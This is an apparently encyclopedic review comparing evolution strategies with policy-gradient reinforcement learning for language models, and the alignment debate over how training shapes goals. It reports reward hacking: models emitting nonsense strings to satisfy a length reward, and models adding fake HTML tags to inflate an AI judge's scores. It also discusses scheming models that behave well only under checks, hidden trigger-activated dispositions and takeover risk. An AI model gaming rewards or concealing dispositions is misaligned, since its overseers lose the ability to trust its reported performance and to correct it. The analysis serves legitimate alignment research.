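*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two tries and did better with more. With enough tries, the original Qwen2.5 models also overtook the versions trained with reinforcement learning, but never the ES versions.

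Hayes and colleagues then counted the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained and lost through training. A gained problem is one the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, and a lost problem is the reverse.

| Test | Gained with ES | Lost with ES | Gained with reinforcement learning | Lost with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
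| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

ES also gained more problems in these counts, so it does not keep the original model's range of answers merely by learning very little. However, the reinforcement learning model in the table was OatZero, a published model, so the two differ in more than the type of noise. On GSM8K, Hayes and colleagues trained both versions themselves.

The reinforcement learning model gave practically the same wrong answer every time on more than a quarter of the problems it lost. The ES model's wrong answers were more varied. This difference can matter even when nobody can check the answers. When each model answered many times and its most common answer was taken as final, ES overtook reinforcement learning as the number of answers grew.

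### Why policy gradients can narrow the range of answers

Entropy, a common measure of variety, is high when a policy spreads its probability over many options and zero when it always picks the same one. A large fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse. Ba and colleagues tracked the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the model trained on GSM8K. Entropy fell substantially under GRPO and changed little under ES.

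A small example shows how a policy gradient can reduce variety even among correct answers. Suppose a softmax policy can solve a problem by a common method or a rare one, or get it wrong. Both correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.7. The expected REINFORCE update changes each answer's rating by the learning rate times the answer's probability times its advantage. With a learning rate of 1, one update gives:

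| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Change in rating | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common method | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.675 |
| Correct, rare method | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.097 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | −0.7 | −0.21 | 0.228 |

Both correct answers have the same advantage, but the policy samples the common one six times as often, so the common answer's rating rises six times as much. The rare method becomes less likely even though it works. Pass@K still improves on this problem, because the total probability of a correct answer rises from 0.70 to 0.77. The update can hurt performance on other problems if the model's preference for the common method carries over to those where only the rare one works.

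Ba and colleagues cite a general formula for the change in entropy H under such an update, where η is the learning rate, pₐ the probability of action a and Aₐ its advantage:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log pₐ, pₐAₐ).

Entropy falls when the actions that are already likely tend to have positive advantages, as they do for a model that is usually right.

This can't fully explain the difference between the methods because, as shown earlier, REINFORCE and ES have the same expected update when σ is small and ES scores sampled answers. Adding noise to the actions instead of the parameters therefore doesn't by itself narrow the range of answers more. The difference must come from how GRPO and ES depart from this limit in practice.

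One difference is that GRPO samples small groups of answers, which usually miss rare ones. If the probability of a correct answer falls close to zero, GRPO almost never samples it again, so it can't reinforce it. The random weight changes in evolution strategies can still make that answer more likely.

GRPO's clipping also favours answers that are already common. With a limit of 0.2, one batch can raise the probability of a token in a good answer from 0.60 to 0.72, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Hayes and colleagues mention a variant of reinforcement learning that raises the upper limit for this reason.

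ES also often scores a different kind of answer. In Ba and colleagues' GSM8K runs, each perturbed model gave only its top-rated answer. If that answer is already correct under every perturbation, making it more probable doesn't raise the score, so the scores give ES little push to remove the alternatives. This can't explain all the results, because ES still had the higher Pass@32 in the harder mathematics runs, where it scored sampled answers.

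Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the smoothed objective of ES, which favours weights that still work after a perturbation. Ba and colleagues point instead to the variety within the population. If two perturbed models solve a problem with probabilities of 90% and 10%, one try from each has a 91% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for two tries from a single model with the average probability of 50%. But training produces only one model. To prove that this updated model inherits the advantage, Ba and colleagues assume that its success rates stay close to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the population, which they say experiments could test.

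GRPO may also narrow the range of answers more than ES because it changes the model's outputs more. Schweighofer and colleagues found that, at similar accuracy on Countdown, GRPO shifted the model's output probabilities on that task much further than ES did, despite moving the weights far less. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, GRPO also raised Pass@1 more than ES did. Comparing the two methods at equal Pass@1, for instance by stopping GRPO early, would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of how far training has gone.

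## Robustness and reward hacking when the parameters carry the noise

Even with unlimited samples, ES and REINFORCE would optimise different smoothed objectives unless the noise scale σ were close to zero. ES averages the return over a neighbourhood of weights, so it favours weights whose neighbours also have high returns.

This has led some researchers to expect ES to be less prone to reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is measured instead of doing the intended task. If a hack works only at very precise weights, the average return over nearby weights will be poor.

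### A narrow peak and a broad one

Suppose a policy has a single weight θ, and its expected return, already averaged over its actions, has two peaks:

J(θ) = 10 exp(−θ²/(2 × 0.1²)) + 5 exp(−(θ − 4)²/2).

The peak at θ = 0 has height 10 and width 0.1, and the peak at θ = 4 has height 5 and width 1. REINFORCE climbs J itself, on which the narrow peak is twice as high. ES climbs the average of J over θ + σε. Averaging turns a peak of height h and width w into a lower and wider one, with height

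hw/√(w² + σ²).

| σ | Height of the narrow peak | Height of the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.18 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The heights are equal when 1/(0.01 + σ²) = 25/(1 + σ²), which gives σ ≈ 0.18. **Above this value, the best weight for ES is at the broad peak, although the policy there earns only half as much.**

However, an ES run that starts on the narrow peak may not leave it. Smoothing lowers the peak, but it remains a local maximum until σ reaches about 1.1, six times the value at which the preferred peak changes. Smoothing also widens the narrow peak, so ES can climb it from further away.

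Action noise smooths the return too. If θ were the mean of a normally distributed action with a fixed standard deviation of σ, and J gave the return for each action, REINFORCE and ES would maximize the same function. The methods differ when a solution is fragile under one kind of noise but not the other. Suppose a language model earns a reward only for outputting an exact password. Changing any token loses the reward, so the solution is narrow in action space. But if the model gives each correct token a much higher probability than the alternatives, it will still output the password after small changes to its weights, so the solution is broad in parameter space.

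### Comparison with finite differences

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, 2017) tested whether this preference for broad peaks occurs in practice. They first used artificial landscapes with two parameters to compare ES with finite differences, which estimate the slope from very small changes to the parameters.

On a ridge that narrows as it rises, finite differences followed the ridge to the end, but ES with a large σ stopped partway, where too many of its perturbations fell off the sides. On a slope covered with small local peaks, finite differences got stuck on one, while ES with a large σ passed over them all.

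Another landscape was a hill with a hole at the top where the return was zero. With σ = 0.16, ES moved its centre into the hole because the perturbed policies landed on the high rim. Their average return was good, but the policy at the centre, the one a user would normally keep, had zero return.

ES with σ = 0.18 could also cross a flat strip of zero return when some of its perturbations reached higher returns on the other side. When there were no higher returns there, ES stayed where it was. Finite differences crossed the strip only with momentum, which continues in the direction of earlier steps, but momentum also carried them into the strip when there was nothing to gain on the other side.

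*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the ES and finite-difference estimates converge as the population grows. Its finite differences use the same random perturbations as ES, with the same σ, so the two formulas differ only by R(θ) times the average perturbation. This term is the effect of using R(θ) as a baseline, and it averages to zero. Both estimates follow the smoothed objective, so the proof doesn't conflict with the results for very small steps.

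### Walking robots with perturbed weights

Lehman and colleagues then trained a network of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They compared ES with TRPO and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and mutates them. They took policies trained by each method that earned about 6,000 points and added random noise to their weights.

The robustness score is the median return of 1,000 perturbed copies of a policy divided by the return of the original. ES policies kept a significantly larger share of their return than policies from either of the other methods, in a test of ten policies per method with noise of σ = 0.02.

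The genetic algorithm also adds noise to the weights, but it selects each candidate for its own return and doesn't directly reward having nearby weights that also perform well. It needed a σ of only 0.00224 to train successfully, and its policies were less robust than those of ES even when tested with this smaller noise. TRPO never perturbs the weights, yet its policies were significantly more robust than those of the genetic algorithm. Noise in the weights is therefore neither sufficient for robustness nor the only source of it.

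The main test used the same noise that the ES policies had trained with, so the result mainly confirms that ES optimizes its objective. Lehman and colleagues left open whether ES policies also cope better with other disturbances, such as changes in the environment.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, noise in a language model's weights did more harm after ES training than before it, partly because the trained model had more accuracy to lose. ES doesn't simply lead to flat regions, because a large enough gain in J can outweigh the smoothed objective's penalty for extra curvature. Raising σ increases that penalty, but on Sudoku, performance after 300 updates also fell when σ was too large.

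### Training a model to give short answers

The main evidence on reward hacking comes from an experiment in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer concisely, with the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|,

measured in characters. They used only two training prompts, a sum (3 + 5) and a question about whether penguins can fly, with the reference answers "8" and "No". The reward depends only on length, so answering "7" to the sum earns as much as answering "8".

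With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes exploited this flaw by producing short strings of nonsense symbols instead of words. Stronger penalties prevented this. Qiu and colleagues saw no such hacking with ES, even without a penalty.

Each model was tested on eight other simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over four training runs. The reward is rescaled so that 1 is a perfect length and 0 is 2,000 characters off. Divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is zero if they are unchanged, and a token whose probability has doubled contributes about 0.19.

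| Method | Reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

Hacking occurred in the first two settings, and the figures for those settings leave out the models that hacked. ES earned similar rewards with less divergence, and its results varied much less between runs. This agrees with the smaller output changes that Schweighofer and colleagues found on Countdown.

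Qiu and colleagues treat low divergence as a sign that the model has kept its earlier abilities, but neither divergence nor reward measures whether an answer is correct. The models' answers were also still far from the shortest possible on average. Even a reward of 0.919 corresponds to an average error of about 160 characters, though a few long answers could account for much of this.

### Two explanations for the absence of hacking

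Qiu and colleagues argue that ES optimises a distribution of solutions, which is harder to hack than a single one, because a hacked solution usually doesn't have good solutions around it. They conclude that models trained with ES are also less likely to lose the ethical safeguards of the original model.

They also point out that sampling every token gives GRPO more chances to find a hack. This explanation is separate from the first, which concerns whether the hack survives averaging. Suppose the original model gives a nonsense reply with probability 1 in 1,000. GRPO sampled 30 answers to each of two prompts for 1,000 updates, or 60,000 answers, so it would produce the reply about 60 times even if training never made it more likely. The perturbed models in ES give only their top-rated answer. If the usual reply has a probability of 50%, a perturbation has to shift the difference in log-probability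 between the two replies by about 6.2 to make the nonsense reply the top-rated one. ES might therefore avoid the hack because its perturbed models never produce it.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't test whether ES resists a hack that earns more reward than doing the task as intended, because a short correct answer already earns the maximum reward. The learner only had to reach one of several solutions with equal reward.

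### Why a hack need not be fragile

The post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* on the forum LessWrong describes the paper's first version, from September 2025. It reports a couple of hacks by ES too, though far fewer than with reinforcement learning. One commenter objected that ES only estimates the gradient of expected reward, so it shouldn't behave very differently. The commenter later accepted that a larger σ smooths the objective and favours wider peaks, but still doubted that this would generally reduce hacking.

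Their reason is that whether a behavior counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted, and neither the model nor the reward function represents reward hacking as a category. If so, there is no reason to expect hacks to share a simple property such as sensitivity to weight noise.

Some reward hacks are robust to noise in the weights. The simulated humanoids that Mania and colleagues trained by random search tended to stand still and collect the bonus for not falling, and standing still is easier to preserve under this noise than walking. The hack in the password example is also robust, since a model that strongly prefers one string will keep producing it.

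Smoothing can even favour the hack. Suppose an honest solution earns 1 but takes 20 steps, each of which still works under a perturbation with probability 99%. A one-step hack earns 0.9, and its step works with the same probability. The honest solution earns more without noise, but with noise its average return falls to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, while the hack's is 0.89. REINFORCE on the unperturbed weights would therefore favour the honest solution, and ES would favour the hack.

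The size of a hack's reward also matters. Another comment in the thread imagines 1,000 perturbed models, of which one finds a hack worth 100 and the rest earn 1. ES moves towards the hack because its reward is so much larger than the others. If the task capped rewards at 1, a hack this rare could add at most 0.001 to the average. Smoothing therefore offers more protection on tasks with capped rewards than on those where a hack can earn far more than any legitimate solution.

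### Evidence on flatness and reward hacking

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide the best evidence that some hacks are fragile. They trained language models using REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and penalized the squared length of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions.

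In one experiment, the reward came from a second language model that scored answers to school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, the trained model learned to raise the judge's scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, while its true accuracy fell. The gradient's norm grew as the hacking began. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, training without a penalty reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

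The size of the gradient doesn't measure how narrow a peak is, because the gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, narrow or wide. Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness more directly in a summarisation task by perturbing the weights 32 times and recording the largest drop in reward. As training settled, sharpness fell and the learned reward became more accurate on the model's current answers. This supports a link between flat regions and accurate rewards, at least for that task.

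They also gave REINFORCE a preference for flat regions by adding a penalty, which shows that such a preference doesn't require ES. They warn that the penalty could even cause reward hacking if the reward has flat but incorrect maxima, although they hadn't observed this.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against the view that hacks have nothing in common in parameter space. In its mathematics experiments, the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking. But these results describe the path of training, and updates that change direction sharply can still lead to a broad peak in reward.

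*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) describes how small changes to a model's weights can quickly undo safety training, so that the model complies with requests it used to refuse. The study therefore investigates whether training that perturbs the weights, as ES does, can make refusals more robust. Such training could help if the reward measures refusals. If the reward measures only puzzle scores or brevity, the smoothed objective doesn't protect refusals, and the random walk of ES might damage them.

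Changing the search method also doesn't remove the incentive to hack. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept the weights fixed and searched for better instructions for the model. The optimised instructions still contained reward hacks, described in plain language. A hack that can be written as an instruction probably doesn't depend on exact weights.

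### Experiments that would separate the two views

One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed plotting the reward around hacked solutions against perturbation size. Researchers could do this by adapting the perturbation tests in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* to compare pairs of models trained from the same original with the same method, where both earn the same reward but only one does so by hacking. The hacked models should lose reward faster across many kinds of hack if fragility explains the absence of hacking, but which model loses reward faster should vary from task to task if the objection is right.

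A second experiment could test whether ES hacks less only because it fails to find hacks. Researchers could start both ES and GRPO from a model that already hacks on some of its answers, and let the perturbed models in ES sample their answers instead of always giving the top-rated one. If ES then hacks as much as GRPO, it probably avoided hacking on the conciseness task because it never tried the nonsense replies. If ES still hacks less, and the difference shrinks as σ decreases, smoothing is the more likely cause. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published either experiment.

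## The alignment argument that gradients shape a mind while selection only filters it

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have long argued about whether training resembles natural selection. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but most people don't make that their main goal. If training works like selection, an AI system might also end up with goals nobody intended.

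Some participants reject the comparison because training changes the computations inside the agent directly. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a robot for picking up trash, for example, strengthens whatever routines it used to recognise the trash and move towards it. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue in *AI is easy to control* that this direct access makes AI systems much easier to shape than animals or people. Another participant compares evolution to editing the blueprint of a house, and gradient descent to visiting the house every day and directing the repairs.

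Others see the two processes as closely related. *Models don't get reward*, a LessWrong post, describes reinforcement learning as selection. The training program scores a batch of actions and then changes the parameters to make the good ones more likely, but the model never receives the reward. Some also argue that repeated mutation and selection approximates gradient descent when the mutations are small.

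This debate runs together several claims, and some of them are true while others are false.

### Learning from correlation with outcomes

In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Abram Demski argues that learning to act is harder than learning to predict. A learner that predicts gets the right answer each time, which shows which way to adjust, but one that acts sees only the result of the action it took, not what the alternatives would have led to. Demski calls this the "gradient gap" and suggests that a learner that acts needs a second system to predict future reward. Demski treats evolution as an exception because each genome's reproductive success already provides the direction.

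In the comments on the post, a reader objected that REINFORCE also learns without a second system. Demski at first disagreed, because REINFORCE credits all the actions in an episode with that episode's reward, which assumes that their effects end with the episode. The reader then suggested a version without episodes, in which each reward reinforces all earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. Demski accepted this as a plausible counterexample, but suspected that it works only if the agent keeps returning to similar situations.

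Because the score averages zero, a penalty that the agent would have received regardless of its actions does not change the policy update on average.

Demski also argued that evolution gets richer feedback, since it compares many genomes in each generation while an agent takes one action at a time. But this difference depends on how many trials go into each update. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, just as ES compares several sets of weights.

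Demski further objects that running a policy many times in a simulator amounts to having a good model of the environment. That is a fair point about much of reinforcement learning, but it applies equally to ES, which also needs repeated trials and has to keep each perturbation long enough to measure its return. **The claim that only evolutionary methods learn by correlating variation with outcomes is false for policy gradients trained on outcome rewards.**

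### How far the white box extends

Pope and Belrose call AI systems "white boxes". In a comment on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Pope explains that they mean an optimiser with access to the inside of a system controls it better than one without, and that this has almost nothing to do with whether people can interpret a network.

REINFORCE has this access only up to the sampled action, and it treats the path from the action to the reward as a black box. Pretraining is different, as explained below.

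Demski's post describes an earlier attempt to assign credit inside a system. In the 1970s John Holland began work on learning classifier systems, which were made up of many small rules. A rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. This allowed parasitic rules to earn money by activating useful rules without contributing anything. One group of researchers gave up on local payments and instead evolved whole sets of rules, which succeeded or failed together.

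Demski regards backpropagation as the correct version of Holland's scheme. That is right for a network whose loss is a known function of its outputs. But in REINFORCE, a computation can get credit for an action that had nothing to do with the reward, so something like the parasite can survive.

White-box access also does not settle whether advanced AI will be safe. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes treats the terminology as a minor issue and argues that competition and poor coordination could lead to an AI takeover even if the technical problem is easy to solve.

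### Whether a reward approves of the reasoning

An update can strengthen any computation that raised the probability of a rewarded action, whatever the computation's purpose. So a reward doesn't necessarily strengthen good reasoning and weaken bad reasoning, even though the update reaches the model's internal computations.

The discussion of *Models don't get reward* includes an example from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right.

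A policy with two weights reproduces this problem. Let the log-odds of going right be

z = w₁c + w₂,

where c is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The weight w₁ makes the agent go towards the coin, and w₂ makes it go right regardless. In training, c is always 1, so both weights have the same derivative and REINFORCE always changes them by the same amount. If they start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, they might reach 2 and 4, and the agent then goes right 99.8% of the time. With the coin on the left, z = −2 + 4 = 2, and it still goes right 88% of the time.

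In this training environment, REINFORCE always updates the two weights equally, so the difference between them never changes. ES updates them equally only in expectation, and noise makes the difference drift at random, so the agent's behaviour with the coin on the left would depend partly on chance. The environment gives neither method any information that favours the intended rule.

Changing the training data solves this problem. If the coin is on the left in half the episodes, the updates to w₁ still add up, but the updates to w₂ strengthen it in some episodes and weaken it in others. The two rules then lead to different actions, so they earn different rewards.

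One model might give a helpful answer because it aims to help, and another because it aims to appear trustworthy until people stop checking. If both motives make the same answer more likely, rewarding that answer can strengthen either.

A language model's written reasoning is a special case because its tokens are themselves sampled actions. With an outcome reward, every token gets the advantage of the final answer, so a flawed argument that happens to reach the right answer also becomes more likely. Rewarding each step separately could penalise the flaw, but only if the grader detects it in the text.

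### Whether training can create a desire for reward

Turner's essay led to a related dispute over whether policy gradients would make an agent care about reward for its own sake. Some commenters argued that training can't reinforce behavior the agent has never tried. Others replied that if a weight controls how much the agent cares about reward, the gradient will increase that weight.

A formula shows when each side is right. Suppose the log-odds of action 1 are

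z = h + kq,

where h is a habit, q is the agent's own estimate of how much more reward action 1 will bring, and k is the weight it gives to that estimate. If p is the probability of action 1, and r₁ and r₀ are the two returns, the expected REINFORCE gradient for k is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)q.

If the estimate q has the right sign, this is positive even when k is zero, so the agent doesn't need to have acted on the estimate before. But the network must already compute q, and the action must still vary. If the habit alone makes the agent choose the better action almost every time, k hardly grows.

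Language models meet the first condition more easily than the simpler agents Turner had in mind in 2022, because pretraining has already taught them what reward is. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

### Dispositions that don't show in behaviour

Pope and Belrose argue that gradient descent would make an AI system less likely to secretly plan to kill people, because the circuitry behind such a plan "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance".

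*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* rejects this, arguing that a capable agent with almost any goal would try to score well in training if it understood that doing so served its goal. Gradient descent would then improve the agent's ability to score well without changing that goal. The post offers an argument but no experiment. Each estimator's effect on the disposition depends on how the disposition is connected to the rest of the network.

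Some dispositions have no effect on any sampled action. Suppose a model would behave differently on reading a date after 2040, but no such date occurs in training, so the circuit behind this behavior stays switched off. The derivative of every action's probability with respect to that circuit's own weights is zero, so REINFORCE doesn't change them. ES gives them random changes that average to zero, and this drift may eventually damage the circuit, regardless of whether the disposition is harmful.

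Weight decay, a common addition to training, can also erode an unused circuit because it shrinks every weight slightly at each update. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that gets no other updates loses 95% of its size in 100,000 updates. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and the same coefficient, it loses only 0.1% in 10,000 updates. An unused circuit could therefore disappear during a long pretraining run but survive a short period of reinforcement learning almost unchanged.

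**Other dispositions share weights with computations that training uses.** In the three-weight example, one REINFORCE step on the input (3, 4, 0) moved the weights from zero to (0.09, 0.12, 0). That step also affects how the agent acts on inputs it has never seen. The action rises by 0.72 on (4, 3, 0), falls by 0.75 on (−3, −4, 0), and stays the same on (−4, 3, 0). A disposition tied to one of these inputs would strengthen, weaken or stay the same, depending on how that input overlaps with the training input. At small σ, ES makes the same change on average, with added noise.

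Pope and Belrose's argument works best for a circuit that is active in training but not yet connected to the output. A hidden unit with an output of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0 has no effect on the action, but the derivative with respect to that weight isn't zero, so REINFORCE will connect the unit if that makes rewarded actions more likely. Later updates can then change the unit's incoming weights too. This could turn a circuit for plotting into one for the task, but only if the circuit is active and a small change would make it useful. Training may strengthen planning skills that serve both the plot and the task.

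Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies a similar argument to "schemers", models that behave well in training only as a means to a hidden long-term goal. A schemer needs extra reasoning to check whether good behaviour still serves that goal. If this reasoning is never used in training, it might atrophy and leave a model that seeks "fitness", meaning whatever training selects for, as an end in itself.

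The formula suggests that if the check runs on every input and always concludes that the model should behave well, training can still update its weights, because the check contributes to the rewarded actions. These updates would tend to make the check reach the same conclusion more firmly on inputs like those in training. Its conclusion on very different inputs, such as convincing evidence that training is over, would depend on how those inputs overlap with the training inputs.

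**Perturbing the weights could reveal some hidden dispositions.** Suppose a model's log-odds of misbehaving are −20. It would misbehave about twice in a billion sampled answers, so REINFORCE would almost never get to penalise it. Now suppose ES perturbs the weights, which shifts the log-odds with a standard deviation of 10, and each perturbed model gives its more likely response. About 2.3% of the perturbed models then misbehave. With 30 perturbations, about half of updates include at least one such model. If misbehaviour lowers the return, ES moves the weights away from it.

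This advantage has limits. ES may only lower the log-odds to, say, −30, where about 1 perturbed model in 740 misbehaves and there is little pressure to lower them further. The circuit could still be intact, and a trigger that raises the log-odds by 35 would activate it. If the reward fails to penalise the misbehaviour, or even favours it, ES won't suppress it and may strengthen it.

| Disposition | REINFORCE | ES |
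|---|---|---|
| Has no effect in training, even under perturbation | Leaves it unchanged | Makes it drift at random |
| Shares weights with active computations | Changes it as a side effect | Makes the same average change at small σ, with added noise |
| Appears when the weights are perturbed | Leaves it almost unchanged | Weakens it if it lowers the return, strengthens it if it raises the return |

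Neither method reliably removes hidden dispositions. ES can act on some that REINFORCE does not, the opposite of what one would expect if gradients shaped a mind and evolutionary methods only filtered it.

### Limits of the comparison with biological evolution

ES resembles biological evolution less than its name suggests, partly because the two vary different things. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) points out that the animals of one generation collectively perform billions of steps of learning, all of which is lost when they die. Selection then only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. ES instead perturbs the weights of the finished policy, so the next update starts from everything the policy has learned so far.

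In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asks whether gradient descent is better compared to the learning rule that evolution built into the brain than to natural selection. Byrnes replies that evolution does mostly design a learning algorithm, though he notes that others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. He adds that evolution is often used to show that an agent trained with some reward function won't necessarily aim to maximise that reward, but that this point doesn't depend on evolution.

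*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) is a computational study of how selection could give neural networks a structure that improves later learning. The journal eLife judged the study useful but its evidence incomplete.

Biological selection also combines variations differently. Suppose three organisms with trait values of 1, 2 and 3 leave 0, 1 and 2 offspring, which inherit the trait exactly. The next generation has values of 2, 3 and 3, so the average rises from 2 to 2.67. By the Price equation, this rise equals the covariance between trait and number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. With number of offspring as the return and a learning rate of σ², ES would also move its centre from 2 to 2.67.

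So the average changes by the same rule in both cases, but the populations change differently. ES discards all three candidates and draws new ones around 2.67, a value that no organism has. Biological selection never merges a generation into one weighted average. If the organisms at 1 and 3 thrived equally while those at 2 died out, the centre of ES would stay at 2, where the return is worst, whereas biological selection would keep both successful groups, and the population might eventually split into two species.

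The claim that mutation and selection approximate gradient descent is also only partly correct. Suppose each round produces one mutant, θ + σε, and keeps it only if it does better than its parent. If the return is nearly linear, the mutant does better whenever its mutation has a positive component along the gradient. The average movement per round is then σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, in the direction of the gradient.

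But this distance doesn't depend on how steep the slope is, whereas a plain gradient step is longer where the slope is steeper. Every successful mutant also carries its random changes at full size, while ES averages them over the population. Critics on the forum raised similar objections about step size and noise. Defenders replied that common optimisers such as Adam also change the step size, which is true but doesn't address the noise.

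Both processes can reach solutions only through a series of small changes, a limitation that matters for alignment. A participant in the debate gives the example of wolves with sniper rifles, which would have an enormous advantage but will never evolve. In the discussion of *Models don't get reward*, its author likewise separates the claim that a model would score highly from the claim that training is likely to produce it. An argument that a scheming model would earn a high reward establishes only the first claim.

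### Pretraining uses a different gradient

Much of the debate refers only to "gradient descent", which covers both reinforcement learning and pretraining. In pretraining, the correct next token c is known, so the learner can directly differentiate the model's log-probability of c. Computing this gradient, ∇log π(c), doesn't require sampling an action or correlating it with a reward.

Suppose the model instead had to guess the token, with a reward of 1 for the correct one and 0 for any other. The expected REINFORCE gradient would be

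E[R ∇log π(a)] = π(c) ∇log π(c).

The expected REINFORCE gradient has the same direction as the pretraining gradient but is multiplied by π(c), the probability the model gives the correct token. If that probability is 1%, the REINFORCE gradient without a baseline is zero for 99 samples in 100 on average, while pretraining provides the full gradient every time.

Pope and Belrose's white-box description fits pretraining much better than reinforcement learning, because in pretraining the optimiser has access to the whole path from the weights to the loss. Even so, the loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens, so two models that predict every training text equally well have the same loss, even if they compute their predictions differently and would behave differently on other inputs.
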